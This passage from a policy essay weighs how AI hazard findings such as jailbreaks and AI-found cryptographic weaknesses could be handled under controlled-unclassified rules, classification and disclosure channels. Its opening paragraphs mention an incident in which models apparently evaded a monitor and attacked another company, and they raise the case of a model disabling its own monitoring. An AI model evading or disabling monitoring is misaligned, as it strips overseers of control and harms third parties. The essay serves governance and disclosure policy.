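Publishing even findings like this can cause harm. A report could include a working technique for evading a monitor that other developers may also use. Later models could also be trained on published transcripts and learn how earlier ones avoided detection. The first problem calls for a short delay or a redacted passage, and the second for keeping the transcripts out of training data, so neither requires hiding the incident.

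Still, one incident doesn't show that voluntary disclosure is enough. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, which would have made the incident hard to conceal. If a model had disabled its monitoring inside OpenAI and harmed nobody else, the company could have kept quiet about it. CUI can't solve that problem, because it restricts the spread of information and doesn't require a private company to report anything. For findings about a model's behavior, a duty to report would probably do more good than a new secrecy marking.

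### Proposals for an unclassified tier

Explicit proposals to use CUI for AI hazard findings are hard to find. Most published proposals concern the route a report should take rather than the marking on it.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a central coordinator to give defenders time before a dangerous AI capability became widely available. Developers and others who found such a capability in a model would report it to the coordinator, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare defenses.

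Longpre and colleagues made a related proposal for outside researchers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a center that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. They worried that a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on other companies' models, but researchers have no reliable way to tell all the affected companies.

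The government has moved in a similar direction. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats among critical infrastructure operators. GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse, began work a year later.

These channels would depend heavily on people without clearances. An executive agency that ran one would possess the reports it received, so it would have to decide whether each was CUI, even if the channel's designers had not considered this. The proposals would therefore be stronger if they included a suitable CUI category and a standard sharing agreement.

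The NSA's reported plan to require clearances is closer to classification than to CUI. Supporters can argue that cryptography is exceptional, and Altman called it "a little bit of special case". But Reuters noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, even in cryptography, and American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s ultimately failed.

University research raises a separate objection to an unclassified tier. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should use classification unless a statute provides otherwise. If a university team discovered a new jailbreak with a federal grant, a CUI clause in the grant could conflict with that policy. Universities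 value the directive because officials must justify secrecy under the stricter classification system instead of quietly restricting research through contract terms.

### Moving a finding up to classification

A finding should move from CUI to classification when a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal it, the harm would last much longer than the repair would take, and a small group can do the necessary work. The method for attacking widely used cryptography probably meets that test. The flaw in the scheduling program doesn't, because too many people need the details and a patch will soon make them less useful.

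The timing of a classification decision matters as much as the test used to make it. Suppose CAISI sends a finding to 40 engineers as CUI, and a month later an official decides it should be Secret. The engineers are no longer entitled to read it. Their laptops, chat channels and backups now contain classified information on networks never approved for it, and someone has to find and remove every copy. The company may have to stop work on the repair during the cleanup.

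Engineers who already know the finding can't be made to forget it. The government could start the security clearance process for them, but that takes months, and some may not be citizens or may not want to answer questions about their private lives. In the meantime, it could ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. An engineer who received the finding from CAISI under an agreement would already have accepted some limits, but one who discovered it independently at the company might have no obligation to the government.

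This could produce two identical documents with different legal status, one classified in an NSA safe and the other on the server of a company that is free to publish it. The classified copy would be safer, but an attacker would go after the company's copy instead.

Agencies can avoid much of this by deciding early. Executive Order 13526 has a procedure for contractors, licensees and grantees who produce information they think should be classified. They must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer that tests its models with CAISI under a voluntary memorandum may not be any of these, but its agreement could copy the procedure with a shorter deadline.

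For the first few days, CAISI could limit a serious finding to perhaps ten named people while officials decided how to handle it. That delay was acceptable for the cryptographic weaknesses, which had always existed and posed no immediate threat, but it would be much harder to justify for a flaw that criminals were already using against hospitals.

Officials can also classify part of a finding. If the NSA improved on a developer's attack, it could classify the improvement and leave the original as CUI. The executive order allows an agency to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a single jailbreak might be CUI, but a list of the best jailbreaks for every major model, with notes on which had worked for biological questions, might deserve classification.

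### Moving a finding down to publication

A finding should become public when a repair has made it safe to release, or when keeping it secret hurts defenders more than attackers. A software flaw can usually be published some weeks after the patch. Before publishing a jailbreak, the agency should check whether it still works on other developers' models.

Independent discovery is a harder trigger. If a university abroad published the same cryptographic attack, the American copies would not automatically lose their protection. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorized disclosure of identical or similar information does not automatically declassify information, and CUI has a similar rule. Government experts might then be the only people in their field who couldn't discuss the attack freely. An agency should therefore prepare a public explanation before any rediscovery and designate an official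 who can approve its release the same day.

The cryptographic findings also show why scientists may need to see a dangerous result before it is safe to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Governments and companies are about to spend large sums based on that claim, but outside cryptographers can't check it properly without knowing what the weaknesses are.

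The government could let a small group of independent cryptographers read the findings and publish a signed judgment on the new standards, leaving out the method of attack. The outside review of Anthropic's lattice results is a partial model, although those results were then published. Under CUI, the reviewers could start as soon as they had signed an agreement, on a computer more secure than the rules require. If the findings were classified, each reviewer would need a clearance first, and the foreign experts whose judgment people abroad would trust most might never get one.
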